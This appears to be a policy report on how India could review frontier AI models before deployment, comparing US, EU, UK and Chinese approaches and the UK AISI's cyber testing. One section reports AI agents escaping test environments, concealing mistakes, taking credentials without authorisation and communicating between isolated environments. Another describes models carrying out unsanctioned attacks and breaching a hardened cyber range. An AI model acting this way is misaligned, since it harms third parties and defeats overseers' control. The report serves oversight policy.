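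The Accord gives the government no role in reviewing models before deployment. Companies do not have to notify officials of a new model, give them access or wait for an answer. The outside auditor checks a company's controls, which is useful but different from checking what a particular model can do. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). ABC News reported that by early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

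The third layer could still be useful to India. If outside auditors write reports on these six companies, Indian officials could ask to see the reports as a condition of a government contract, without needing a new law. However, the companies have not promised to show the reports to any government.

### The European Union: legal duties with no approval step

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers of general-purpose models, wherever they are based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission can hear about a model before its training has finished.

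A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before it offers the model, which gives officials someone to hold to account. The contact person CERT-In requires has no comparable responsibility for a model's safety.

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They must evaluate any model with systemic risk, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Developers that follow its safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model around the time of launch. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

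The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents from a developer. If the documents do not show whether the developer is complying, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can request access through a programming interface or ask for the source code. Depending on the findings, the Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market.

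The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, which includes all the leading American developers. Even €15 million is more than a hundred times the largest fine for ignoring CERT-In.

The Act lets developers launch a model without the Commission's approval, and officials would normally use their strongest powers after launch. Even so, a company that expects an evaluation has a reason to test its model properly beforehand. How strong that reason is depends on how often the Commission evaluates models, and it has had the power to do so for only four months.

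The EU AI Act probably does not let the European Commission evaluate, restrict or order changes to a model that its developer is still testing internally. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research or prototyping before that point. The developer's duty to notify the Commission can begin before the model reaches the market, so the Commission may know that the model exists and may learn something about the developer's plans for managing its risks.

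The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system performs at its intended purpose. A model that gets out of its test environment and accidentally breaks into another company's network does not fit this definition well. The Commission could argue that the model was no longer just in testing once it had affected outsiders, or that the developer's safety duties for models already on sale extend to their successors. Neither argument seems sure to succeed. Other EU laws, including those on computer crime and data protection, would still apply.

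India's law could close this gap by attaching the duty to a stage of development, such as the end of training, as well as to the launch. The duty would be harder to enforce against a company with no Indian customers for the model. The EU's leverage comes from the size of its market, and a developer that has not yet decided to sell a model there has less to lose.

### The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

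The UK government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so developers choose whether to offer one and agree on the terms of access with the institute. The institute's staff then run the tests, sometimes on a version with fewer safeguards. They give their findings to the developer, which decides whether to fix anything and when to launch. The institute cannot delay a release or take a model off the market.

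Developers cooperate partly because the institute's experienced researchers can find weaknesses that a company's own team has missed. Government testers can also draw on knowledge of cyberattacks or weapons that companies do not have. Cooperation also earns developers goodwill with a friendly government. The institute's budget is around $80 million a year, roughly eight times that of its American counterpart, according to a comparison in ABC News.

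The weakness of the arrangement became obvious in September 2026. On the 22nd, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share the new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. *Politico* first reported the request, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026). Neither company had confirmed it to Kelly's publication when the article appeared. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

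Kelly wrote that this was the second time that month Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The reported request was for a delay, not a permanent end to access. But a delay of even a few weeks can defeat the purpose of a pre-deployment review, because the developer may launch the model before the tests begin. The institute had to wait even though it had a bigger budget than the American centre and a long record of working with both companies.

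India should probably expect no better treatment than the UK, one of the United States' closest security partners. A voluntary agreement would still be worth having. The IndiaAI Safety Institute could sign one immediately, without a new statute, and testers can learn things from unreleased models that they could not learn from published ones. But India could not safely rely on the agreement alone for review, because a request from Washington could suspend it just before an important launch.

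### China: filing before a public launch

China's rules come closest to a licensing system. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from any company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots for the general public. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so a laboratory can train and test a model without a filing.

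In China, a company first assesses its own service or hires someone else to do it. It then files with its provincial cyberspace office, which examines the application before it goes to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials see the assessment, a description of the training data and the company's own test questions, and can try the service themselves. Although this is legally a filing, companies have to treat it as an approval because they cannot lawfully offer the service until the regulator accepts it.

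China's cybersecurity standards committee published detailed instructions for the assessment in 2024. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also has to show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Indian officials could sensibly borrow the last requirement, because without it a model that refused everything would pass.

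Many of these questions concern political content, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". Others cover discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct. A good score shows that a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects, but it is little evidence of whether the chatbot could help someone break into a power grid. India would presumably want different questions. A democratic government that made chatbots pass a test of acceptable answers would also face a serious free speech objection, and critics could point to the origins of MeitY's March 2024 permission rule.

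The Chinese system is more open than the American one in one respect. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed the filing, and anyone can read the instructions for the assessment. Under the 2024 instructions, a company that builds a public service on someone else's model must choose one that has completed the filing, and it can check the lists to confirm this.

That rule makes it very hard for a foreign model to enter the market through a Chinese app. The regulator can also have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. China can accept these limits because its own companies build strong models and are under its ordinary legal authority. India could require the same of Indian apps, but if a foreign developer declined to file, many of those apps would have to stop working or switch to a weaker model.

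### Which of these sources of leverage India has

India's strongest asset is its market, but no Indian law makes access to that market depend on a model's safety. Its telecom and camera schemes show that it can run an approval system, though not yet for products it cannot replace. Technical skill is the asset it could build without waiting for Parliament or anyone abroad.

| Government | What it can stop | Main source of leverage | Does India have it? |
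|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing under the June order; exports and foreign access under other laws | Jurisdiction over the developers | No, for the strongest models |
| European Union | Sale of a model, usually after launch | Large market with binding duties | The market, but not the duties |
| United Kingdom | Nothing | Technical skill and good relations with developers | In part; the Safety Institute is a loose network |
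| China | Public launch of a service | Permission to operate, backed by strong domestic models | For telecom equipment and cameras, but not for AI models |

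## Designing a pre-deployment review for India

### The reported testing requirement

In mid-November 2026 the Indian government was reportedly considering a rule that developers must put their most powerful AI models through security testing before the public can use them. Akila News (2026), a Gujarati-language news site, reported this on 16 November, citing a report it did not name. It said MeitY might publish its consultation paper in December and give companies, experts and citizens about 60 days to comment. Regulators for banking, the stock market and telecoms might write rules for their own industries, and the government might take legislation forward in Parliament's Budget session. The site added that all of this was still under consideration and that the government had issued no final rules.

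One site's summary of an unnamed report is weak evidence for any particular design, but it is consistent with the reason MeitY later gave for delaying the paper. Hindustan Times reported on 6 December that MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models.

Even the purpose of the tests is unclear. Akila News described them with the Gujarati word *suraksha*, which can mean security or safety. A narrow security test would check whether outsiders can steal the model or trick it into leaking data. A safety test would check whether the model can harm other people, such as by helping someone break into a bank. Akila News wrote that the government had in mind the risks that extremely powerful models could create, which suggests the tests would cover at least some safety risks.

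A bill in the Budget session seems unlikely unless the government has already drafted most of it. If MeitY published the paper on 7 December, a 60-day comment period would end on 5 February. If it published on 31 December, the period would end on 1 March. The session usually runs from late January to early April, so officials would have one or two months to read the comments, settle the design and get a bill through the Cabinet and into Parliament. MeitY took about ten months to finalise its draft Guidelines, even though they were not binding.

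### Deciding which models to review

The law would need a trigger, meaning a test for deciding which models officials review. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, the model's measured abilities, its number of Indian users, and its use in a sensitive sector.

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, slightly above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

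The same threshold in India would hardly affect developers who rely on the IndiaAI Mission's chips. Assuming a generous 400 trillion calculations per second for each chip, the Mission's 9.3 million GPU-hours come to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations. If all 237 projects had pooled their computing power, they would have had roughly enough to train one model at the threshold.

The main advantage of a compute trigger is that developers know early, often before training starts, how much compute a model will use. But compute is a poor measure of danger. Training methods improve, so a model below the threshold next year may match one above it today. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to reason. And Indian officials have no way to count the calculations in an American data centre, so they would have to trust the developer's number.

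Measured capability is closer to what worries the government, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs a full review. The law could require developers to run a short set of standard tests and report the scores, with a full review only for models that score above a threshold. Because developers would be testing their own models, the rule would need penalties for false reports and occasional checks by outsiders.

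The government would also have to decide how much of the threshold to publish. The US benchmark is secret, so companies cannot tell in advance whether their models meet it. India could publish the standard but keep the individual test tasks secret. The standard could be, for example, that a model can find and exploit a serious flaw in widely used software without human help. Companies would then know which capabilities meet the threshold but could not train their models on the tasks.

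A rule could trigger review based on a model's number of Indian users, which indicates how many people it might affect. A new model has no users on launch day, so the rule would have to count users of the developer's existing products. It would cover a popular chatbot that gives children bad advice in Hindi but not Mythos, which is much more dangerous if misused but available to very few Indians.

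The reach of a trigger based on sensitive sectors would depend on how far the government lets those sectors use foreign models. The government may ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier ones, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). If so, the trigger would mostly catch models used in places like banks and hospitals. Such a trigger also fits more naturally as a duty on the organisation using the model. For instance, TRAI's October draft for telecom companies would require approval before they use AI, according to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026).

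Chetan Mangalwedhe, chief executive of TalentiFi-X, suggested two different triggers in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). He would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian lab trains one at frontier scale, or until a system deployed in India causes systemic harm in an area such as credit, hiring or health. He argues that India overwhelmingly deploys other countries' models, so a blanket law could burden startups that build on them. But harm from a deployed system comes too late to trigger a review before its deployment. The first trigger would also leave out every foreign model, including the strongest ones Indians use.

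Indian agencies have treated small companies inconsistently. In March 2024 the government said its short-lived permission rule would not apply to startups, according to iTnews Asia's *India drops plan to require approval for AI model launches*. In November 2026 CERT-In published AI security audit guidelines with four tiers of risk and no exemptions or relaxed standards for small firms with high-risk or critical systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). CERT-In's position makes more sense for frontier models, because a model's ability to hack a bank does not depend on how many people its developer employs. Startups that only build on someone else's model could be exempted if the duty fell on the model's developer.

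CERT-In did not state the legal basis of its guidelines, when they apply or what happens to organisations that ignore them. A foreign developer's lawyers would ask about all three soon after receiving a review notice.

The most workable trigger probably combines compute, measured capability and user numbers. A compute threshold could determine which developers must notify the government, since compute is easy to measure and known early. Measured capability could determine which of their models get a full review, and user numbers could determine how much testing a model needs in Indian languages and with children in mind.

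### Which releases and updates count

A developer can offer the same model through its own app, through a programming interface that other companies build on, or as a download. If the law covered only apps, a developer could skip review by selling the model to an Indian company that puts it in its own app. Covering the programming interface would close this gap and save work, because one review of the model could serve hundreds of products. The companies behind those products would still be responsible for what they add, such as access to customers' bank accounts.

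The law would have to specify who is responsible for what. Nadkarni observed that India's Parliament is still asking basic questions about responsibility, intermediary status, safety and redress while the government promotes large-scale AI adoption. A review law that left those questions open would let the developer and the app maker blame each other.

Limited previews are harder to classify. If Indian law counted a preview like that of GPT-5.6 as deployment, the review would have to come before it, when developers are least willing to share a model. If it did not, India could run its own tests during the preview, with little or no delay to the public release. Exempting small previews seems better, provided that the law caps the number of users, because a developer could otherwise release a model to ten million people and call it a preview.

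Updates after launch need a rule of their own, because officials cannot repeat every test for each one. Reviewing only models with new names would let a developer make large changes quietly. Officials could ask for a fresh review in four cases:

- the developer has trained a new underlying model;
- the developer's own tests show a substantial rise in a dangerous ability;
- the model gains important new powers, such as running code or acting on the internet without supervision;
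- the developer removes or weakens a safeguard.

For everything else, a short notice would be enough. Each new version should always be compared with the last version officials reviewed. If it were compared with the previous update instead, a developer could turn a harmless model into a dangerous one through many small updates without ever triggering a review.

The review would also need an exception for urgent fixes. A developer that discovers a simple way around its model's safeguards should be able to fix them that day and tell the government afterwards.

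### What developers submit and how long officials have

Most importantly, the developer should give officials supervised access to the model, ideally including a version with fewer safeguards. Officials would also need the developer's test results, the planned launch date, a list of the tools the model can use, and a contact who can answer technical questions quickly. They should ask whether other governments have tested the model, and with what results.

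India has little reason to demand a copy of the model's parameters, because reviewers could run most of the same tests through a secure connection or on the developer's premises. A government copy would also be an attractive target for thieves and foreign spies.

A deadline helps only if the law states when the clock starts. Officials should be able to pause the clock when a file is incomplete, but if they can pause it whenever they like, a 30-day review can legally last six months. The law could allow one pause, for a fixed number of days, and require officials to list everything missing in a single request.

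### What officials can do with the result

The mildest response is for officials to note the result and perhaps warn banks or power companies about it. They could also let the launch go ahead with conditions, such as requiring the developer to restrict the model's strongest cyber features to verified security professionals, or to fix safeguards that fail in Tamil before offering the model in that language. Such conditions deal with a specific problem and let people use the rest of the model.

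A delay makes sense when the developer can fix the problem within a known time. Officials should have to state what would end the delay, because otherwise it becomes a refusal they never have to justify. An outright refusal would be rare and hard to sustain, since it means blocking a model that people in other countries are using. It would need written reasons and a quick appeal to someone outside the agency.

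Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an AI testing specialist and chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told Business Standard that for high-risk and frontier AI, a regulator should be able to demand testing, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay unsafe releases. Lower-risk uses would stay under voluntary standards. Ordering fixes is probably the most useful of these powers, because it gives the developer a way to launch.

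### Notification, timed review or licence

A notification duty is the lightest form of pre-deployment review. The developer tells the government about the model before launch, hands over its own test results and launches when it chooses. This would cause almost no delay, and a small team could run it. Officials would have more time to prepare than they do now. But they would be relying on the developer's tests, and if the results alarmed them, they could do little except ask the developer to wait.

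A time-limited review with automatic clearance gives officials a fixed period to test the model. If they raise no objection by the deadline, the developer can launch. A slow agency loses its chance to object before launch instead of delaying the developer, who can plan around a known date. But an understaffed agency may let models through untested while the public assumes it approved them. A public register should therefore distinguish models that officials tested from models cleared because the deadline passed.

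Under a licence, the developer cannot launch until officials agree. This gives the strongest protection when a mistake would be irreversible. It also gives officials a reason to be slow, because the public will blame them for approving a model that causes a disaster, but few people will notice the benefits lost while an application is pending. MeitY's permission rule of March 2024 was a licensing requirement with no criteria or deadline for approval.

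Accepting foreign test results could shorten either a timed review or a licensing process. A model's ability to attack a computer network is much the same in India and Britain, so India would gain little by repeating a competent British test. It would gain more by testing what foreign governments are likely to leave out. Padmanabhuni listed Indian languages, regional accents, gender, caste, religion and socioeconomic differences.

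India would have difficulty getting the results of foreign tests. The US government keeps its findings secret, and a developer would have to agree to pass on British ones. Indian law could encourage developers to share a full foreign report by offering them a shorter review in return. A one-line statement that a model passed should not be enough, because officials would not know which version the testers examined or what they looked for.

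Indian commentators worry about depending on other countries' judgements. Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) reported that after the White House Accord in September, experts called for rules specific to India on deepfakes, cyberattacks and other AI risks. Hindustan Times' opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and India will inherit their answers. This is a good argument against adopting foreign standards wholesale, but a weaker one against using foreign evidence, as long as Indian officials decide for themselves what the evidence means.

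Krishnan told an interviewer in July that India wanted a "well-calibrated set of rules", with guardrails that bind platforms without stifling innovation, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). A general licence would be hard to reconcile with that. The best fit is probably a notification duty for all frontier models, with a time-limited review for the few that cross a capability threshold and credit for tests done abroad. The government could keep a licence in reserve for models whose dangerous abilities no developer knows how to control.

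### An illustrative calculation of the delay

Suppose three developers each release a new model every 60 days, and India reviews each model for 30 days, starting on the day it launches abroad. These numbers are illustrative, but the pace is realistic. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July 2026 and GPT-6 Sol 75 days later, on 22 September.

Each developer releases about six models a year, so India carries out about 18 reviews a year. If the releases are evenly spaced, a new review starts every 20 days and lasts 30, so one or two are running at any time. Indian users get each model 30 days late and 30 days before its successor appears abroad, so they spend half their time one version behind.

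The share of time users spend behind is the review time divided by the time between releases, up to 100%. The average number of reviews running at once is that ratio multiplied by the number of developers. The table shows the effect of changing only the review time.

| Review time | Average number of reviews running | Time Indian users spend behind |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.35 | 12% |
| 14 days | 0.7 | 23% |
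| 30 days | 1.5 | 50% |
| 45 days | 2.25 | 75% |
| 60 days | 3 | 100% |
| 90 days | 4.5 | 100%, with half of it two versions behind |

Covering more developers creates more work for officials but does not make users wait longer, as long as there are enough testers. With eight developers and 30-day reviews, India would carry out about 49 reviews a year, with an average of four running at once, and each model would still be delayed by 30 days.

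A shortage of testers would quickly create a backlog. One team that spends 30 days on each model can finish about 12 reviews a year. If 18 models arrived in the first year, about six would be left waiting at the end of it, and a new model would wait roughly six months for its review to start. Automatic clearance would let those models through untested, while a licence requirement would keep them off the market until the team reached them, by which time their developers would have released several successors.

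Two teams would have enough capacity on average, but releases aren't evenly spaced. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September. If all three developers in the example launched on the same day, two models would be reviewed immediately and the third would wait 30 days for a team to become available. Officials would clear that third model on day 60, when its replacement came out.

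When the review starts matters as much as how long it takes. If a developer gave India access 20 days before launching a model abroad, a 30-day review would delay Indian users by only ten days, leaving them behind for a sixth of the time. With 30 days' early access, they would not be behind at all. India would therefore gain more by persuading developers to share models early than by cutting a week from its tests.

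The rule on updates also greatly affects officials' workload and how long users wait for new versions. If each of the three developers changed its model weekly and every change needed a 30-day review, officials would have to conduct 156 reviews a year, with about 13 running at once, and users would always be about four versions behind.

Being one version behind would affect some users more than others. Someone who uses a chatbot to summarise letters may never notice, but a software company competing with foreign rivals probably would, and so would a bank trying to find its own security flaws before an attacker does. A new version may also be safer than the one it replaces, in which case the review would leave Indian users with the less safe model for a month.

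### Open-weight models

India could review an open-weight model before publication only if the developer submitted it voluntarily or was subject to Indian law. A Chinese company that publishes a model online and sells nothing in India may be neither willing nor obliged to submit it.

A strict rule could therefore burden mainly Indian developers. An Indian lab would have to wait for clearance before publishing its model, while Indian companies could download a stronger Chinese one immediately. The government could reduce this unfairness by applying the same capability threshold to everyone, which few Indian open-weight models would reach at present.

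Open-weight models also need a different test, because users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, often at modest cost. A test showing that the original version refuses to help with an attack therefore gives little reassurance. Testers should assume that someone will remove the model's refusals, and find out what it can do without them.

India can still do useful work after a model is published. Testers could examine a downloaded copy, warn defenders about dangerous abilities and publish advice on using the model safely. The government could also put duties on organisations within its reach, such as Indian cloud companies that offer the model as a service or banks that build on it. These steps would protect ordinary customers but would not affect a criminal running the model on a private computer.

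Reviews of closed models may also help India prepare for open-weight ones, which have tended to reach the abilities of the best closed models after some months. If a review finds that a closed model can break into a common type of power-grid software, officials can expect an open-weight model to do the same before long and use the time to get the software fixed. This early warning may be one of the more valuable results of a review, even if India doesn't stop the launch.

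### Users and attackers outside the review

Indian users could also reach a closed model while it is still under review. Some would use a VPN to appear to be in another country, and companies with foreign offices could open accounts there. People with the strongest reasons to get access, including attackers, are the most likely to make the effort, while everyone else would wait for the review to end.

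If a review took a long time, some people would switch to an open-weight model, possibly one with weaker safeguards than the closed model under review. A short review with a firm end date gives them less reason to switch.

A more serious limit is that an Indian review does not protect India from attackers abroad, who can use a model against an Indian hospital the day it goes on sale outside India. Holding the model back from India would leave Indian security teams without a tool their attackers have. Any review law should therefore let CERT-In, NCIIPC and the operators of critical systems use a model for defence while officials are still testing it, if the developer is willing to provide it.

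### Incidents before deployment

Several of the most worrying events of 2026 happened before any launch. In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help, escaped from a closed test environment. They worked together and gained access to credentials linked to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour, according to Business Standard. These included models concealing mistakes, acquiring credentials without authorisation and communicating between supposedly isolated environments. The escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed also began in test environments.

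A review that starts just before launch comes too late to prevent such incidents, because the harm comes from the developer's own use of the model, sometimes long before the developer has decided whether to sell it. Government testing could even add to the danger if the test environment is poorly secured.

Useful duties would cover how developers run their experiments. Developers should keep powerful agents off the open internet unless a test needs it, and keep real passwords and customer data out of test environments. Someone should watch the agents as they work and be able to stop them immediately. These precautions are basic, but they take time and money, and a company racing its competitors has reasons to skip some of them. An independent auditor could check that they are in place before a risky experiment begins.

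When a model escapes, the developer should promptly tell the organisation whose systems it entered, preserve the records and inform the relevant government. India's present arrangements would not cover much of this. CERT-In's six-hour reporting rule helps when an Indian company notices an intrusion, but the developer may know about it first. India also plans a national AI Incident Database to collect reports of safety failures, biased outcomes and security breaches from companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society. But the database is meant to monitor risks after deployment, according to NewKerala (2026). Extending it to incidents during development would be a small formal change, but foreign developers would still have to be persuaded or required to report.

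Existing criminal law is a poor substitute for pre-deployment review. The Information Technology Act could apply if an escaped agent entered an Indian company's network, but its hacking offence requires someone to have acted dishonestly or fraudulently, which would be hard to prove against a developer whose experiment went wrong. The Act also allows compensation without proof of dishonesty, but the victim would still have to show that the developer was responsible for what its agent did, and then collect the money from a company abroad.

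India has more influence when the developer wants to launch. It could require the developer to list every serious incident during the model's development, explain what it changed afterwards and submit an outside auditor's report on its test environments. Officials could delay the launch if the answers were poor. The requirement would give developers who care about the Indian market a reason to contain their next model properly, although it would not undo an earlier attack, and a company that never offered the model in India could ignore it.

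For models trained in India, the government could act much earlier. It already decides who gets subsidised time on the IndiaAI Mission's chips, so it could require recipients to use secure test environments and report incidents promptly. That would probably not need a new law, and Indian labs could adopt the precautions before their models are powerful enough to cause this kind of trouble.

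## Who would do the testing and what tests can show

A review is worth the delay only if the testers can learn something the developer has not already told the government. The IndiaAI Safety Institute is the obvious body to do the testing in India. It has the right mandate but, on the public evidence, little of the capacity needed.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Vaishnaw announced the institute at the end of January 2025. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) described a "hub and spoke" design, in which research institutions and companies join a hub incubated by the IndiaAI Mission and take on projects. A few months later, IndiaAI published a call for partners that gave the institute a mandate focused mostly on research. The institute is to develop Indian tools and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) and strengthen India's preparedness for "next-generation AI systems",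 the part of the mandate closest to testing frontier models.

The call opened on 9 May 2025, and IndiaAI later extended the deadline by a month, to 9 July. Universities, government agencies, companies and startups could all apply. Each chosen partner sets up a "cell", and the institute divides the work among the cells by expertise. A cell needs a leader with more than ten years' experience in AI and at least three technical staff, one of them based at MeitY in New Delhi, according to TICE News' *India Opens Call for Partners to Build Safe & Trusted AI Ecosystem*. The partner pays at least half the cost and cannot spend IndiaAI's money on hardware.

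These terms suit academic research better than the urgent testing of an unreleased model. Ten cells of the minimum size would have 30 technical staff, but only ten would work in the same building, and the staff would answer to different employers. A developer would have to trust every employer whose staff tested its model. Some of those employers might be AI companies, and no developer will want a competitor's staff examining its next product. The institute could avoid this problem by keeping unreleased models at the hub and giving the cells other work.

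IndiaAI's call predates the choice of partners and gives no budget or total staff number for the institute. Neither the call nor the *India AI Governance Guidelines* describes a completed test of a frontier model. The IndiaAI Mission projects that the Guidelines mention concern subjects such as reducing bias, protecting privacy, explaining a model's decisions and making a model forget particular data. These projects are worthwhile, but they would not show whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems. The committee asked the government to give the institute adequate resources and a dedicated secretariat, which suggests that the institute did not yet have them in November 2025.

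Even the institute's formal status is unclear. On 7 October 2026 Sudeep Shrivastava, the IndiaAI Mission's chief operating officer, said that 13 projects were in place under its Safe and Trusted AI programme. The Mission intends to add more following the "formal constitution" of the Safety Institute, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). That phrase could mean that the government had recently constituted the institute or that it had yet to do so.

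Shrivastava argued at the India Mobile Congress in New Delhi that India and other countries should be part of the consultations that produce safety rules. Shortly before, the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents. He cited Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons for proper guardrails. India would have more influence in the consultations if it brought its own test results.

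Mayank Vatsa, an AI researcher at IIT Jodhpur, said India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date", and that none of the scientific models use benchmarks developed independently in India. The first claim looks too strong if taken literally. In August 2026 AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras, and the company Josh Talks AI launched an evaluation platform called Voice of India. It covers Indian languages, accents and dialects, as well as safety, cultural appropriateness and Indian legal reasoning, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). Vatsa may have meant that India has produced no safety benchmark that the world's leading developers use, which is harder to dispute.

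### How much of the model testers can reach

The least demanding form of access is the public interface, the chatbot or programming interface that customers use. Testers can use it without anyone's permission once the model is on sale in India. It is also the right version for checking whether safeguards work in Tamil, because it is the one the public uses. But it is poor for measuring dangerous abilities. If the model refuses to attack a simulated power company, testers learn that the safeguard blocked their request, but very little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed it. The developer can also see the questions and might suspend a tester's account for repeated questions about hacking.

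Testers therefore also want a version without safeguards, which shows what the model is capable of. Developers rarely give this version to outsiders, so India would need either their cooperation or a law. Testers would still need to test the public version, because a very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer to release than a somewhat weaker one whose safeguards anyone can get around.

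The developer's internal records can explain results that the tests alone cannot. These records include the developer's own test scores, incident reports, and the model's full written reasoning, of which customers often see only a summary. If a model does very well on a set of medical questions in Hindi, for example, the training records might show that the questions were in its training data. The score would then reflect memory and be weak evidence of how the model would treat a new patient. Records also take little effort to share, although developers will worry about trade secrets.

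The deepest access is to the model's weights, which are its trained parameters. Testers with the weights can retrain the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show, and study its internal activity as it runs. The developer of a closed model could instead let testers retrain it through a service, without giving them a copy.

Indian testers already have this deepest access to open-weight models and can practise on them now. The practice would be fairly realistic, because these models are not far behind the frontier. In its 2025 evaluations, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that they trailed the frontier in cyber ability by six to ten months, and it later found a narrower gap. AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

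### Staff, computers and a secure place to work

Access to a model is of little use without people who can test it. A cyber test needs security researchers who can judge whether an attack would work on a real system, and engineers who can build a simulated network and connect the model to the right tools. Tests for biological or chemical risks need specialists in those fields, some of them with security clearance. AISI says it studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. India has many good security researchers, but AI developers also want to hire them and can usually pay more than a ministry can.

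Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. A closed model runs on the developer's machines, so the tester only has to supply the simulated network. An open-weight model has to run on the tester's own chips, which India has. Besides the Mission's existing pool of GPUs, the government has ordered an AI system capable of 1.1 exaflops, or about a billion billion calculations a second, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. Partner cells cannot buy hardware with the Mission's money, but the government could reserve time for them on chips it already subsidises.

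A secure facility may take longer to arrange. Testers who ask a model to carry out cyberattacks have to be sure that it attacks only the systems they built for the test. AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its own routine cyber evaluations. On 1 October 2026 it described security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. It had also found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. Since even an institute with AISI's experience is still improving its containment, India should start by running dangerous tests at one well-guarded site, which would be easier to protect than a dozen university departments. The universities could test for problems that don't require containment, such as bad legal advice in Marathi.

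### The British cyber test of December 2026

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, is a good example of what a government laboratory can do. The institute had built a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence) called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Earlier ranges had a weakness planted for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none, and its security controls were stronger. The testers told the models to take administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no further guidance.

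| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Henry de Zoete, chief executive of the institute, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

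The institute had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve consecutive runs of about 15 hours each would take more than a week, so the testers must have run several at once. At the median cost, all twelve come to about $2,000. But the range had taken five months to design, build and secure, with help from the American security company SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The testing was quick and cheap only because the institute had already put so much time and money into preparation. An agency that started to build its tests when a developer gave notice of a launch would not have them ready until several model versions later.

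The test also gave the British government an independent check on OpenAI's rating of its own model, which it could not have got by reading the company's documents. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability, having rated GPT-5.6 Sol below that level in June. The institute found that its results supported the "Critical" rating for both Astra models, and Sol's failure on the same range fits its lower rating. A test like this would be even more valuable if a developer had rated its model too low.

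The conditions of the test matter a great deal, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists many of them. Several made the attack easier than it would be in real life:

- The models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe what a member of the public can get the released version to do.
- The network had automatic protection but no active defenders, human or AI, to notice the intrusion and respond.
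- A setup error gave the models more starting access than the designers intended and let them skip a stage of the attack.
- One standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

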